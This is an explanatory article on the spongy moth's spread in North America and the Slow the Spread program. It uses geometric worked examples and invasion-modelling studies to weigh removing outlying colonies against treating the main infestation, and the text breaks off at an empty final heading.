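# Slowing invasion fronts by removing outlying colonies: the spongy moth and the Slow the Spread program

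## The spongy moth and the ways an invasion can be managed

The spongy moth (*Lymantria dispar*) is an insect native to Europe, North Africa and Asia. Its caterpillars prefer oak leaves but can feed on more than 300 kinds of tree and shrub. It has lived in North America for over 150 years and is still spreading there. Americans called it the gypsy moth until 2022, when the Entomological Society of America adopted the new name because the old one can give offence, so most of the research on it uses the old name. Since 2000 the US Forest Service, with other federal and state agencies, has run a program called Slow the Spread along the moth's advancing edge. Its crews find and remove small colonies ahead of the main infestation, to slow the moth's spread rather than rid the continent of it.

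### Release at Medford

The American spongy moth population began in one backyard in Medford, Massachusetts, near Boston. Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist interested in silk moths, brought egg masses to his home and reared the caterpillars there under netting. Some escaped in 1868 or 1869. *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) repeats an early account in which storm winds tore the net. Trouvelot hunted for the escaped insects and destroyed those he found, so the founding population was probably tiny. Neighbors began complaining of caterpillars and stripped trees about twelve years later. Massachusetts began a serious attempt at eradication in 1890, but it failed.

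### Life cycle and damage

The moth has one generation a year. The eggs overwinter and hatch in April or May, as the trees come into leaf. Newly hatched caterpillars can hang from silk threads until the wind carries them off, which entomologists call ballooning. They feed for six to eight weeks, pupate for about two more, and emerge as adults that do not eat and live for roughly a week. Males can fly, but females of the European strain, from which the American moths descend, cannot. A female releases a scent, waits for a male to track it to her, and lays all her eggs in a single mass close to where she emerged.

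A female spongy moth may pupate and lay her eggs on something other than a tree. Full-grown caterpillars look for shelter before they pupate, which can be a bark crack, the underside of a picnic table or the wheel of a parked trailer. The female lays a few hundred to a thousand eggs in a mass covered with buff hairs, and the eggs stay there from summer until the next spring. If somebody tows the trailer to another state in October, they carry the eggs with it.

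Coleman and Liebhold (2023), in *Slow the Spread*, a Forest Service report on the program's first twenty years, put the cumulative area that the moth has defoliated since the 1920s at more than 39 million hectares, including 5.2 million in 1981, the worst year. Moth numbers stay low for years, then build to an outbreak that lasts one to three years and usually collapses when a fungus and a virus spread through the caterpillars. Across a region, outbreaks return every five to ten years. An oak that loses its leaves in June can often grow a second set the same summer, but this draws heavily on its reserves. Trees tend to die after several consecutive years of severe defoliation (above 75 percent), although conifers can die after one. Forests that are more than half oak and stand on poor soil often lose the most trees. People who live among the trees also have to endure droppings falling from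 the canopy and caterpillar hairs that cause rashes.

Coleman and Liebhold estimate that the moth occupies only about one-third of its possible range in the United States. Among the uninvaded areas, forecasters expect the heaviest tree losses in the Ozarks, the Cumberland Plateau and the southern Appalachians. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002) gave the invaded share as "less than one-third" in *Slow the Spread*, an article that described the program in its early years. The share has apparently changed little in two decades, though the two estimates define the susceptible area somewhat differently, and the moth could have spread considerably without changing such a rough fraction.

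### Natural and human-aided spread

A caterpillar drifting on a silk thread usually lands between ten and a few hundred metres from where it hatched. Wind sometimes carries it farther, up to 1.6 km over flat ground and more than 7 km in hills, according to Bugwood Wiki's *Gypsy moth*. Sharov and colleagues cite an estimate that drifting caterpillars alone would extend the moth's range by about 2 km a year. But the range grew by about 21 km a year from 1960 to 1990.

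The gap may be wider than tenfold. For an invader that spreads only by small random movements, the standard formula, which J. G. Skellam published in 1951, is

$$c = 2\sqrt{rD}$$

where *c* is the speed at which the edge moves outward, *r* is the population's growth rate and *D* measures how widely individuals scatter in a generation. Liebhold and Tobin (2006), in *Growth of newly established alien populations*, took values they considered realistic for the moth: *r* = 2, which means a roughly sevenfold increase each year, and *D* = 0.003 square kilometres per generation, which comes from an experiment in which researchers released caterpillars and recaptured them. With those numbers the formula yields about 0.15 km a year. The higher estimate of 2 km presumably allows for the occasional long drift, which a single scatter coefficient smooths away. On either figure, ballooning caterpillars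 fall far short of 21 km.

Nor has the moth always moved at 21 km a year. Liebhold, in *Gypsy Moth Spread in North America*, a Forest Service web page, lists these averages:

| Period | Rate of spread (km per year) |
|---|---|
| 1900–1915 | 9.5 |
| 1916–1965 | 2.8 |
| 1966–1989 | 20.9 |

For half a century, the moth advanced little faster than its estimated natural pace, and then it sped up sevenfold. The federal government and the states ran a barrier zone against it for part of the slower period. In *Landscape Ecology of Gypsy Moth in the Northeastern United States*, Liebhold, Halverson and colleagues reconstructed this history from quarantine lists, on which the government had recorded infested counties since 1912. They fitted a model to the spread between 1966 and 1986, using each county's distance from the infested region and how cold it gets in January, and then ran the model forward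 from 1900. It greatly overestimated how fast the moth had moved up to 1950. They wrote that the change had many possible causes and did not settle on one. Any estimate of how much the Slow the Spread program has slowed the moth therefore depends on which years serve as the comparison.

The usual explanation for the difference between natural and observed spread is that people carry egg masses on vehicles, nursery stock, firewood and outdoor household goods. Part of the case for this is that the insect cannot cover the distance by itself, so something else must be moving it. Individual cases also show that this happens. In 2005, a car bought on eBay by someone in Oregon arrived from Connecticut with several egg masses on it, after a journey of some 4,600 km.

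Statistical evidence also suggests that people spread the moth. *Recent Developments in Lymantria dispar Spread*, Walter and Liebhold's chapter of the 2023 report, describes a comparison by Bigsby, Tobin and Sills of counties near the edge of the infestation. New isolated populations turned up more often in counties where more households heated with wood, as one would expect if egg masses travel on firewood. The chapter also describes surges of the range boundary in Virginia and West Virginia that came a year after outbreaks as much as 100 km behind it. If wind had brought caterpillars or adult moths from the outbreaks, traps at the boundary should have caught more males that same summer. The one-year delay fits eggs that people moved in the autumn or winter and that hatched the following spring.

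None of this establishes how much of the spread is due to people. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues say that nobody knows what proportion of new colonies arrives by air or by human transport. Tobin and Blackburn (2008), in *Long-distance dispersal of the gypsy moth*, found that the moth had invaded Wisconsin consistently faster than other regions, and later work suggests that storms blowing west across Lake Michigan contributed. Human transport is probably the main cause along most of the moth's range, but the evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than Sharov and colleagues' "most likely".

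### Stratified dispersal, the front and the rate of spread

Ecologists call this combination of short local movement and rare long jumps *stratified dispersal*. The moth is a standard example of this common pattern. *The spread of non‐native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers animals, plants, fungi and pathogens, treats stratified dispersal as critical to predicting how invasions unfold.

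Suppose a camper van leaves the *main infestation*, the continuous area in which the moth is permanently established, and parks in a wood 30 km beyond it with an egg mass under the bumper. The eggs hatch in spring and the caterpillars drift a few hundred metres. If enough of them survive and mate, they form an *outlying colony*, a small separate population ahead of the main infestation. (Other authors call these satellites, nascent foci or isolated colonies.) This colony and others nearby spread slowly by local drift. After some years they merge with one another and with the main infestation, which then includes the wood. At 2 km a year, drift alone would have taken fifteen years to reach it.

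Haubrock and colleagues distinguish dispersal, which is only movement, from spread, which also requires the arrivals to survive and breed. Most of the moth's new colonies die out on their own, partly because males often fail to find females where both are scarce. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues report that most of the colonies that matter for the general advance arise near the leading edge, so the car in Oregon is not a typical example.

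The *front* is the moving edge of the main infestation. Moths are sparse there and the trees look healthy, so entomologists locate it with traps baited with synthetic female scent. They count the males caught and draw a line on the map where the catch per trap reaches a set number. The line's position depends on the number they choose, so Sharov, Roberts and colleagues (1995), in *Gypsy moth (Lepidoptera: Lymantriidae) spread in the central Appalachians*, drew boundaries for several densities. The *rate of spread* is the distance the front advances in a year, in kilometres. It is negative when the range retreats, as it has on the coastal plain of Virginia and North Carolina, where summers are too hot for the moth.

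For most of the twentieth century, spread rates had to be estimated from county quarantine lists because there were no trap grids, so the old rates might not be comparable with recent ones. Tobin, Liebhold and Roberts (2007) tested this in *Comparison of methods for estimating the spread of a non-indigenous species* and found that crude records of presence or absence gave much the same overall rate as dense trapping. The historical averages are therefore usable, at least over long periods.

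### Eradication, stopping, slowing and suppression

"Fighting" an invasive species can mean quite different things, which differ most clearly in what remains alive afterwards and where.

| Goal | What remains alive | Where agencies have pursued it against the moth |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication | Nothing inside a defined area | Massachusetts in the 1890s; since then, colonies far from the main infestation |
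| Stopping | The main infestation, behind a front that no longer moves | The Hudson River valley, 1923–1941 |
| Slowing | The main infestation, behind a front that still advances | The whole front, in the Slow the Spread program |
| Suppression | The moth throughout the area, in lower numbers | Outbreaks inside the main infestation |

*Eradication* means removing every individual from a defined area, and its success depends largely on the size of that area. It failed in Massachusetts, and again in Michigan after an accidental introduction in the early 1960s. Yet Coleman and Liebhold count successful eradications in 26 states since 1967. In one large case, a recreational vehicle from New Jersey apparently brought egg masses to Compton, Arkansas, in 1982 or 1983. Nobody noticed the moths until 1992, when they had stripped about a hectare of forest. Trapping then revealed moths across 17,604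 hectares. Crews applied pesticide for three consecutive years, and by 1996 trapping indicated that the population was gone.

*Containment* covers both slowing and stopping the spread of an infestation. Stopping is the case in which the rate of spread is zero. Managers leave the main infestation in place and work at its edge. Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth*, describe containment as what managers often turn to once eradication has failed.

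*Suppression* aims to protect trees and residents from outbreaks where the moth is permanently established, usually by spraying from aircraft. It can succeed completely without moving the invasion front. Federal policy uses suppression, eradication and slowing in separate zones, along with a quarantine on goods that might carry eggs.

The terms overlap confusingly because killing off a colony eradicates the moth from one wood but only slows its spread across the continent. *Slow the Spread*, an earlier Forest Service report (Tobin and Blackburn, 2007), describes the program's premise as finding and eradicating new populations before they grow, merge and push the front forward.

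Sharov and colleagues, who were running the program, wrote in 2002 that scientists had long ago given up on eliminating the moth from North America, and that stopping its spread was probably impractical too, but that slowing it was feasible. Their judgment leaves two questions open. The first is which colonies to attack. The outlying ones are small and cheap to treat, but they grow from egg masses produced by the main infestation, and the surges in Virginia and West Virginia suggest that an outbreak well behind the front can drive it forward. The second is whether people can hold back an invader they never eliminate, since the main infestation will start new colonies every year for as long as it exists.

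## Why small outlying colonies can matter more than the main infestation

Whether crews should attack the outlying colonies or the main infestation depends partly on geometry. In *Controlling the spread of plant invasions*, Moody and Mack (1988) examined this question for weeds, which often spread as a large patch surrounded by small new ones. They concluded that destroying some of the small patches greatly helps to hold back the whole invasion, even though the large patch is more noticeable.

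### Edge length and growth

An invader that spreads evenly in every direction from where it landed fills a circle. *Foci, Small and Large* (2010), a book chapter on invasions, describes roughly circular patches of one species as a common pattern in real invasions. A further assumption is that the edge of every circle moves outward at the same constant speed *v*, whatever the circle's size. Skellam's formula supports this for an invader that moves only in small random steps, because the speed it gives depends on population growth and scatter, not on the radius.

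A circle of radius *R* has an edge 2π*R* long. Over a short time, all the ground it gains lies in a thin strip along that edge, so its area *A* grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 2\pi R v$$

A big circle therefore gains more area per year than a small one, but less in proportion to the area it already covers. Dividing the yearly gain by the area π*R*² gives a proportional growth rate of 2*v*/*R*, so a colony with a tenth of the radius grows ten times as fast for its size.

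If *n* equal small circles have the same total area as one large circle of radius *R*, each has radius *R*/√*n*, and their combined edge is √*n* times as long as the large circle's. A hundred small circles therefore gain area ten times as fast as the single large one.

The National Academies' *Biotic Invasion*, a chapter on how introduced species spread, restates this result but attributes it to the ratio of circumference to diameter. That ratio is π for every circle, so the intended ratio is presumably circumference to area. The chapter also explains the geometry in biological terms, noting that many offspring in a large patch land on ground their species already occupies, where they compete with their relatives and do not extend the species' range.

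### A worked example

Suppose the main infestation is circular with a radius of 10 km, and four circular outlying colonies each have a radius of 1 km. Every edge advances 1 km a year, and the circles never touch. The main infestation initially covers 100π km² (about 314 km²), and the colonies cover a total of 4π km² (about 13 km²).

After 20 years the main infestation has a radius of 30 km and covers 900π km². Each of the four colonies has a radius of 21 km and covers 441π km², for a total of 1,764π km². Together, the colonies have grown from one twenty-fifth of the main infestation's area to almost twice its area.

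If crews can clear only 4π km² at the start, they could remove all four colonies, which would keep 1,764π km² free of the invader after 20 years. They could instead trim 4π km² from the edge of the main infestation, reducing its radius from 10 km to about 9.8 km. The edge would regain those 200 metres in about ten weeks, so the main infestation would stay ten weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. After 20 years, that delay would keep about 12π km² free.

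| Years after the start | Main infestation if untreated (km²) | Saved by removing the four colonies (km²) | Saved by trimming the main infestation (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100π | 4π | 4π |
| 1 | 121π | 16π | 4.4π |
| 8 | 324π | 324π | 7.2π |
| 20 | 900π | 1,764π | 12π |

The advantage of removing outlying colonies grows over time. After one year, removing them has saved less than four times as much as trimming the main infestation, but after 20 years it has saved about 146 times as much.

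Trimming the edge every year helps only a little. If crews take 4π km² a year from the main infestation for 20 years, they clear 80π km² in total and finish with about 134π km² less infested ground than if they had done nothing. That is under a tenth of the reduction they could have achieved by clearing the colonies once. Clearing the centre of the main infestation helps even less, because a 4π km² hole there has a radius of 2 km and the surrounding population closes it in two years.

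The geometry also sets a minimum effort for shrinking a patch. Bressan, Marchini and Staicu (2025), in *Optimally Controlled Moving Sets with Geographical Constraints*, model an infested region that expands at constant speed while managers clear a fixed area per unit of time. On open ground, crews can shrink a circular patch of radius *R* that spreads at speed *v* only if they clear more than 2π*Rv* each year. This limit is 20π km², or about 63 km², a year for the main infestation in the example, and about 6 km² a year for a single colony of 1 km radius. Clearing the area in a different order can't lower the limit, because a circle has the shortest edge of any shape with the same area.

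It rises by the same amount every year that the colony goes untreated. Smooth cordgrass, an Atlantic coast marsh grass invading mudflats on the Pacific coast, shows how much more work delay can create. Grevstad (2005), in *Simulating control strategies for a spatially structured weed invasion*, reports that it covered 170 hectares of Willapa Bay, Washington, in 1984. Crews working at the level of effort of the early 2000s could have cleared that area in about half a season. By the early 2000s, the grass covered more than 3,400 hectares.

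### Repeated control

Controlling an invasion once, at the start, is not enough if the main infestation keeps founding new colonies. Moody and Mack therefore expanded their simple model of one-time control into a simulation with repeated control. It began with one large expanding patch, the "main focus", that could keep founding "satellites". Each round of control shrank the main focus, destroyed some of the satellites, or did both. Moody and Mack then compared the area the satellites came to occupy with that of the main focus.

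Control worked much better when managers destroyed even 30 percent of the satellites. This held across the tested variations in how fast the patches grew, how often new satellites appeared, how much of the main focus each treatment removed, and how thoroughly managers found and destroyed satellites.

A figure this low can be enough, even though seven colonies in ten survive each round, as an extension of the worked example shows. Suppose that one new colony appears each year, starting from a single point, and that no colonies overlap. With no control, the colonies cover 2,870π km² after 20 years. The oldest colonies account for most of that area, because a colony's area grows with the square of its age. Now suppose that crews destroy a random 30 percent of the existing colonies every year. Fewer than three colonies in a hundred reach the age of ten, and the expected total area after 20 years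 falls to about 43π km², a reduction of more than 98 percent.

That result depends on crews having another chance each year to find the colonies they missed. If they find 30 percent of colonies in the first year and never find the rest, they reduce the total by only 30 percent, to 2,009π km². A program that misses many colonies each year but keeps searching can do far better than you would expect from its yearly detection rate, provided that no colonies are permanently hidden.

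### What the argument assumes

The case for attacking colonies rests on five assumptions, some much more important than others: all edges advance at the same speed, the circles do not overlap, crews can find the colonies, clearing a square kilometre costs the same everywhere, and new colonies appear at the same rate whatever happens to the main infestation.

Grevstad tested part of the assumption that small colonies and the main infestation spread at equal speeds, using aerial photographs of cordgrass in Willapa Bay from 1994, 1997 and 2000. In 106 paired measurements of isolated patches, the radius grew by an average of 0.77 metres a year, and patches from 0.9 to 57 metres in size showed no relationship between size and growth. This is good evidence that patch size doesn't affect the speed of spread in a plant that creeps outward by underground stems. But Grevstad measured only isolated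 patches, so the edge of a large continuous meadow may advance at a different speed. We also can't infer much from these results about an insect whose males may fail to find females in a small colony.

According to the National Academies' chapter, scattered patches lose their advantage if they expand at a "markedly lower rate" than the large one. In the worked example, the four colonies still match the main infestation's area after 20 years if their edges advance at 0.7 km a year instead of 1 km. Even if they advance by only 37 metres a year, removing them saves as much ground as trimming the main infestation. Slow colonies may not outgrow the main infestation, but they have to be very slow before trimming a square kilometre from it becomes the better use of effort.

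The condition that the circles don't overlap is much harder to meet. For the circles in the example to stay apart for 20 years, each colony's centre must start at least 41 km beyond the edge of the main infestation and at least 42 km from the centre of any other colony. Most of the spongy moth colonies that matter for the moth's general advance start near the leading edge, so overlap is normal.

Suppose that the four colonies lie to the north, east, south and west of the main infestation, all at the same distance from it. Removing them saves only the ground that the main infestation would not have reached by itself:

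| Distance from the edge of the main infestation to each colony's centre | Area saved after 20 years (km²) |
|---|---|
| 41 km or more | 1,764π |
| 20 km | 1,015π |
| 10 km | 490π |
| 2 km | 91π |

When the colonies are 2 km out, overlap eliminates about 95 percent of the benefit of removing them. Removing them still saves more area than trimming the main infestation, which saves at most 12π km². Overlap also reduces the benefit of trimming. Colonies 10 km out cover about 98 percent of the main infestation's edge by year 20, so trimming that edge saves almost nothing unless crews also remove the colonies. Removing colonies also keeps nearby woods free of the invader for some years before the main infestation arrives, a benefit the table omits because it would not appear on a map of the final year.

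Colonies can also overlap one another. If the four start side by side, far from the main infestation, they cover about 496π km² after 20 years, compared with 1,764π km² if they start far apart. Removing one of the four then saves only about 8π km², because the other three spread over nearly all the ground it would have occupied, whereas removing a widely separated colony saves 441π km². Destroying 30 percent of colonies may therefore achieve little where they grow in tight clusters, unless crews clear whole clusters.

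When colonies merge, their total edge gets shorter and they gain area more slowly, but the invader also becomes harder to remove. *Living on the Edge*, a review of invasion fronts, advises managers to keep patches from merging, because several small isolated populations are easier to contain or eradicate than a single large one. Crews can clear separate colonies one at a time, with modest effort for each, but they face one long edge once the colonies have merged.

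Overlap also affects whether an invasion keeps accelerating. The National Academies' chapter describes a classification by the mathematical ecologists Shigesada and Kawasaki in which the range grows slowly at first and then at a higher, steady rate if colonies soon merge with the parent population. The rate of spread keeps rising if they continue to expand independently. A continuous front advancing at a steady speed needs a different calculation from the one for isolated circles, although the same colonies drive it.

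**Colonies that crews can find.** Some invaders, such as sudden oak death, a disease that kills trees in California, spread from places where nobody has noticed them. *Landscape Epidemiology and Control of Pathogens with Cryptic and Long-Distance Dispersal* modeled the disease's spread north from the town of Redway and tested sustained removal of the sources of infection, both at the origin of the outbreak and ahead of it. Within the treated areas, the number of new infections that each infection caused fell from more than ten to less than one, which should end an epidemic. But the disease returned to those areas from outside, and it spread from undetected infections into the region the treatment was meant to protect. Treating ahead of the origin had only a marginal advantage over treating at the origin. These are model results for a pathogen, but they show how removing colonies can work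 wherever crews do it and still fail overall.

The worked example assumes equal cost per area and counts only the 4π km² that crews clear, not the land they search. A belt 20 km wide around the main infestation covers 800π km², 200 times the area of the four colonies. The comparison should include the cost of searching, even though it might be low per square kilometre.

Treatment costs also vary with location. In Grevstad's simulation, clearing outlying cordgrass before the dense meadows took up to 44 percent less effort, measured in square metres cleared. The paper leaves out cost differences because they depend on an agency's equipment and where it works. Herbicide works better high on the shore, where plants stay dry longer between tides, while crushing plants with a tractor works better on young growth lower down.

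Reaching remote colonies can be expensive. The Weed Science Society of America's *Rethinking Invasive Weed Control* (2019) reports an analysis of more than 25 years of data on miconia, an invasive tree, in Hawaii's East Maui Watershed. It found that 99 percent of miconia offspring grew within 549 metres of the nearest parent plant and the rest up to 1,636 metres away. The researchers advised managers to concentrate on that remaining one percent and kill isolated young plants before they seed. Crews have used helicopters to look for such plants (Cambridge University Press, *Rethinking Invasive Weed Control*), and a fair comparison would include the flights in the cost of removing outlying colonies. *Optimal control for management of an invasive plant species* (Whittle, Lenhart and Gross, 2006) examines how to divide a fixed budget between the main population and its outliers.

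The calculation with one new colony a year assumes that shrinking the main infestation does not reduce the number of colonies it founds, which probably undervalues attacks on the main infestation. If the rate instead starts at one colony a year and rises and falls with the length of the infestation's edge, trimming 4π km² from it prevents about 0.02 colonies a year. Over 20 years, those colonies would have occupied about 58π km² on average, nearly five times the 12π km² that the trimming saves directly. The combined saving of 70π km² is still only 4 percent of what crews save by removing four well-separated colonies.

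The length of the edge may be the wrong measure of supply, though. The moth's surges in Virginia and West Virginia suggest that outbreaks deep inside the main infestation send out a disproportionate share of the egg masses. If so, suppressing those outbreaks could reduce the number of new colonies without shortening the edge.

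## When the main infestation is the better target

Moody and Mack compared control plans by the area the invader would cover. Agencies also have to pay crews, find the colonies and answer for the damage the invader does in the meantime. Some researchers who have added these factors since 1988 conclude that the main infestation should receive all or some of the control effort. In *Controlling Established Invaders*, a review of economic studies, Epanchin-Niell and Hastings (2010) explain that the best plan depends on how the invasion spreads, what control costs and the monetary cost of the damage. Much of the disagreement about targets comes from models that include only some of these factors.

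### Seed supply

The main infestation is the better target when the whole population depends on it for growth. *Cross-scale management strategies for optimal control of trees invading from source plantations* (Caplat, Hui and colleagues, 2013) credits this exception to Maxwell and Ghersa (1992). Suppose a weed grows thickly in one field and its seeds blow onto poor ground nearby, where the plants leave no surviving offspring and half of them die each year. If crews clear the poor ground, seed from the field restores the outlying population to half its old size within a year and to 94 percent within four years. If crews instead halve the field's seed output, the outlying population settles at half its old size.

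The main infestation is clearly the better target only if the colonies need a steady supply of new arrivals to persist. In Moody and Mack's simulation, the main infestation also kept founding colonies, but destroying them was still worthwhile because each colony grew by itself once it existed.

Smooth cordgrass colonies can keep expanding without seed from the main infestation. Grevstad modelled a mudflat 120 metres square on which patches creep outward and also scatter seed. She let the grass grow for 20 years, then stopped all seed, from both the dense meadow and the scattered patches, for another 20. The grass ended up covering only 7.4 percent less ground than it would have with seed. Stopping all seed after ten years cut the final area by 43 percent, because the grass had founded fewer patches by then. A meadow alone on open mud ended up half as large without seed. Cutting off the supply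 therefore helps most before the colonies exist or after crews have removed them. Grevstad warned that annual weeds, which rely entirely on seed, may respond differently.

Sometimes managers can't remove the main source. Caplat and colleagues simulated trees spreading from plantations that the owners keep for timber. Each year crews cleared a set number of invaded plots, choosing the farthest from the plantation, the densest, or those on the best habitat. Within a management area, the three strategies worked equally well in 92 percent of the cases in which control had any real effect. In the other 8 percent, clearing the farthest plots first nearly always worked best. Escaped trees mature and shed seed, so the plantation soon stops being the only source. But the number of plots cleared mattered more than which ones crews chose, and in 63 percent of cases control reduced the invaded area by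 less than a tenth whatever the strategy.

The main infestation may matter more when people carry the invader. A busy port sends out and receives more stowaway animals in ballast water than a quiet one. *Spatial heterogeneities of human-mediated dispersal vectors accelerate the range expansion of invaders*, a modeling study, concludes that in such cases managers should weaken the traffic between core areas. *Commonly Rare and Rarely Common*, which compares the abundance of aquatic species, reports that invaders reach high density in only a few "hot spots" and suggests that managers concentrate on those. It bases this suggestion on an analogy with disease control, where a few people cause most infections, and its abundance data don't test the suggestion.

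There is also evidence that an individual at the front contributes more to spread than one in the core. According to *Living on the Edge*, cane toads at the Australian front are bolder and more mobile than those in long-invaded areas. Counting individuals would therefore overstate the core's contribution to spread.

### Budget and density in the cordgrass models

Grevstad also compared two orders of attack on the simulated mudflat. Crews cleared a fixed area each year, starting with either the scattered patches low on the shore or the dense meadow beside the native marsh. Eradication took less time at every level of effort when crews started with the patches. At the lowest level it came 16.6 years sooner, in about 21 years instead of 38, and at the highest it took 5.8 years instead of 7.8.

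Taylor and Hastings (2005), in *Finding optimal control strategies for invasive species*, got a different answer for well-funded programs. They sorted cordgrass plants by density and looked for the best division of money between dense and sparse stands, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best plans found so far. In their model, plants in sparse stands spread faster by underground stems but produced fewer seeds than plants in dense stands. The lower seed production is an example of an *Allee effect*, in which individuals do worse when they have few neighbors of their own species.

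| Model | Yearly budget | Order that won | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grevstad | 500 m² cleared | Scattered patches first | 44% less effort |
| Grevstad | 1,000 m² cleared | Scattered patches first | 32–33% less time |
| Grevstad | 1,500 m² cleared | Scattered patches first | 24% less effort |
| Taylor and Hastings | Low or medium | Sparse plants first | Necessary for eradication |
| Taylor and Hastings | High | Dense stands first | Best division of the money |

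The reversal probably occurs because a well-funded program can destroy the meadows, and most of the seed with them, before the scattered plants fill in. The sparse population that remains reproduces poorly. If a program with little funding starts with the meadows, the scattered patches grow into new meadows before it can finish.

The two models conflict less than the table suggests. Grevstad's has no Allee effect, because a square metre of grass sheds the same amount of seed wherever it grows. Taylor and Hastings found that without an Allee effect, their own model would favor attacking sparse plants first at every budget. The case for attacking the meadows first thus depends on whether isolated cordgrass reproduces poorly.

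Buhle, Feist and Hilborn (2012), in *Population dynamics and control of invasive Spartina alterniflora*, found no evidence of this effect in records of the Willapa Bay invasion, whether they measured crowding by the total area invaded or by the distance between neighboring patches. In their best-fitting model, removing the smallest patches first gave the highest chance of eradication within ten years. Seeds collected in the bay are also evidence against a strong effect. Patten, O’Casey and Metzger (2017), in *Large-Scale Chemical Control of Smooth Cordgrass (Spartina alterniflora) in Willapa Bay, WA*, tested 158 samples from small, isolated plants and found viable seed in about 15 percent, even though many samples had gone moldy in storage. A single patch one meter across yielded about 5,000 seeds that germinated. Earlier field work had found that isolated plants receive too little pollen,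 so a weak Allee effect probably exists. Taylor and Hastings themselves recommended starting with sparse plants, because nobody can be sure that a large budget will last.

The actual campaign in Willapa Bay went differently from any of these models. For years, agencies spent millions of dollars a year on herbicide and machinery while the grass kept expanding. In 2004 they adopted a new herbicide, imazapyr, and within five years the infestation had shrunk from 3,500 hectares to 100. The Washington Invasive Species Council describes helicopters treating whole huge meadows in a few days.

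This shows that the assumption of equal cost per hectare can be badly wrong. A helicopter can spray a solid meadow in one pass, whereas isolated plants hidden in native marsh need people on foot. When a new tool makes dense areas this cheap to treat, there is little reason to leave them until last. The results don't show that treating meadows first was the right order, however, because nobody tried the alternative and the herbicide itself worked better than the old one.

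When crews attack a large stand, the side they start from also matters. Grevstad simulated a long meadow with native marsh along its landward edge, where the cordgrass can't advance. Clearing 200 m² a year from that edge did not shrink the meadow, because it opened a new side for the grass to grow into. The same effort from the seaward edge or from one end eradicated the meadow in 14 to 16 years. Epanchin-Niell and Wilen (2012), in *Optimal spatial control of biological invasions*, likewise found that shortening the exposed edge can be worthwhile.

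### Damage

All of these comparisons measure area or time. Panetta and Cacho (2014), in *Designing weed containment strategies*, identify only two studies of the choice of target that also measure the damage an invader does. One is by Whittle and colleagues, and the other is by Blackwood, Hastings and Costello (2010), in *Cost-effective management of invasive species using linear-quadratic control*. Both favor treating the main infestation and the outlying colonies together.

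Accounting for damage changes which target is better, because most of the harm a colony will do lies years ahead, while the main infestation is doing harm now. In the worked example with four well-separated colonies, suppose a town at the edge of the main infestation makes each infested square kilometre there more harmful per year than one in a colony. If the agency counts only the first year's harm, trimming the edge is better than removing the colonies once the yearly harm per square kilometre is a little over twice as great in the town. It has to be 11 times as great if the agency counts five years of harm, and 77 times if it counts 20. An agency will therefore tend to favor the main infestation if it must show results within a season, and the colonies if it plans for decades.

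Blackwood and colleagues' method may also contribute to their result. They modeled patches of sedentary adults whose offspring travel between patches, and used linear-quadratic control to find the best plan. In the standard form of this technique, cost rises with the square of effort, so doubling the work at one site quadruples the cost. Because the first hour of work at any site costs almost nothing, the cheapest plan tends to include a little work at every site. This is realistic if crews run out of easy ground as they go, but less so if each site requires a fixed outlay, such as a helicopter flight, before work can start.

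Someone who wants to slow the front can accept these results and still keep the rule. An agency can fund suppression for its own sake, as happens under federal policy on the spongy moth. The two jobs conflict when they share a budget. Epanchin-Niell and Hastings think an agency should then weigh costs and damages together, though they acknowledge that uncertainty about both makes this hard.

### The cost of searching

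In the simulations by Grevstad and by Caplat and colleagues, crews know where every plant is, but real crews have to search. Once the Willapa Bay meadows were gone, teams walked some 230 km of shoreline at least twice a year, spaced 4 to 20 metres apart. Patten and colleagues found that crews located and treated an average of 68 percent of the remaining plants in two passes a season. Only about half of the treated plants died, so the population fell by roughly 35 percent a year. They estimated that eradication would take until 2035 at that rate.

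Panetta and Cacho use a formula from search theory to work out what such searching costs. The probability *Z* that a searcher detects a given plant is

$$Z = 1 - e^{-\lambda s w}$$

where *λ* is the plant's detectability in metres (roughly, the width of the strip a searcher effectively covers), *s* is the search speed and *w* is the time spent on each square metre. Returns diminish steeply. Finding 99 percent of the plants takes nearly seven times as much searching as finding half of them.

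The area to search grows even faster, with the square of the distance that seeds travel. Panetta and Cacho calculated how many hours a year it would take to find 99 percent of the plants in the area where 99 percent of a weed's seeds land. Bellyache bush, a shrub whose pods burst and throw seed a few metres, would take 41 hours. Chinese privet, whose seeds travel inside birds, would take about 521,000 hours, or 271 people working full time, which nobody will fund. Panetta and Cacho argue that when managers can't contain a weed by searching, slowing it depends on cutting its seed production, which usually means working where most of the plants are.

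But a program can succeed while finding far fewer than 99 percent of colonies. By the same formula, finding 30 percent takes about one-thirteenth as much searching as finding 99 percent, and in the earlier calculation, destroying 30 percent every year was enough to keep the colonies' total area small. That reduction helps when the search is moderately hard, but finding Chinese privet would still take about 20 full-time searchers.

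Partial searches work less well if colonies reproduce between visits. Panetta and Cacho advise against trying to eradicate outlying colonies of most weeds that mature quickly and have long-lived seeds, since crews would have to return until the last buried seed had sprouted or died. They add that crews can still stop such a colony from spreading by keeping it from setting seed.

The cost of searching can decide which target is better. In the earlier example, the 20 km belt around the main infestation has 200 times the area of the four colonies. If searching a square kilometre costs 0.5 percent as much as clearing one, a single search of the belt doubles the cost of removing the colonies. If searching costs 12 percent as much as clearing, finding and removing the colonies costs as much as clearing the main infestation, and a manager with that much money should at least consider eradication.

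*Economic lessons from control efforts for an invasive species* weighs the cost of finding and removing miconia, an invasive tree, against its damage to Hawaii's forests, including lost groundwater. It recommends reducing the population on Oahu, Maui and Hawaii island. On Kauai, where the trees are sparser and harder to find, a companion analysis, *Control of Invasive Species*, recommends deferring spending. That recommendation contradicts the advice to act while a population is small. It also depends heavily on the estimated cost of finding a tree, which better aerial surveys could change.

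To slow a front, an agency needs to clear ground, so it should compare costs per hectare, including the cost of searching. A high cost per individual in outlying colonies is not by itself a reason to prefer the main infestation. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* (Lampert, 2024) models a moving front using a number called "invisibility", which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a dollar removes as many individuals from a sparse population as from a dense one, which is reasonable for large, conspicuous plants. At 1, the number a dollar removes is proportional to density, as when a pesticide kills a fixed fraction of the insects present. Killing one insect in a colony with a hundredth of the main infestation's density then costs 100 times as much, but spraying a hectare costs the same in both places, as the geometric argument assumes.

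### Choosing a target

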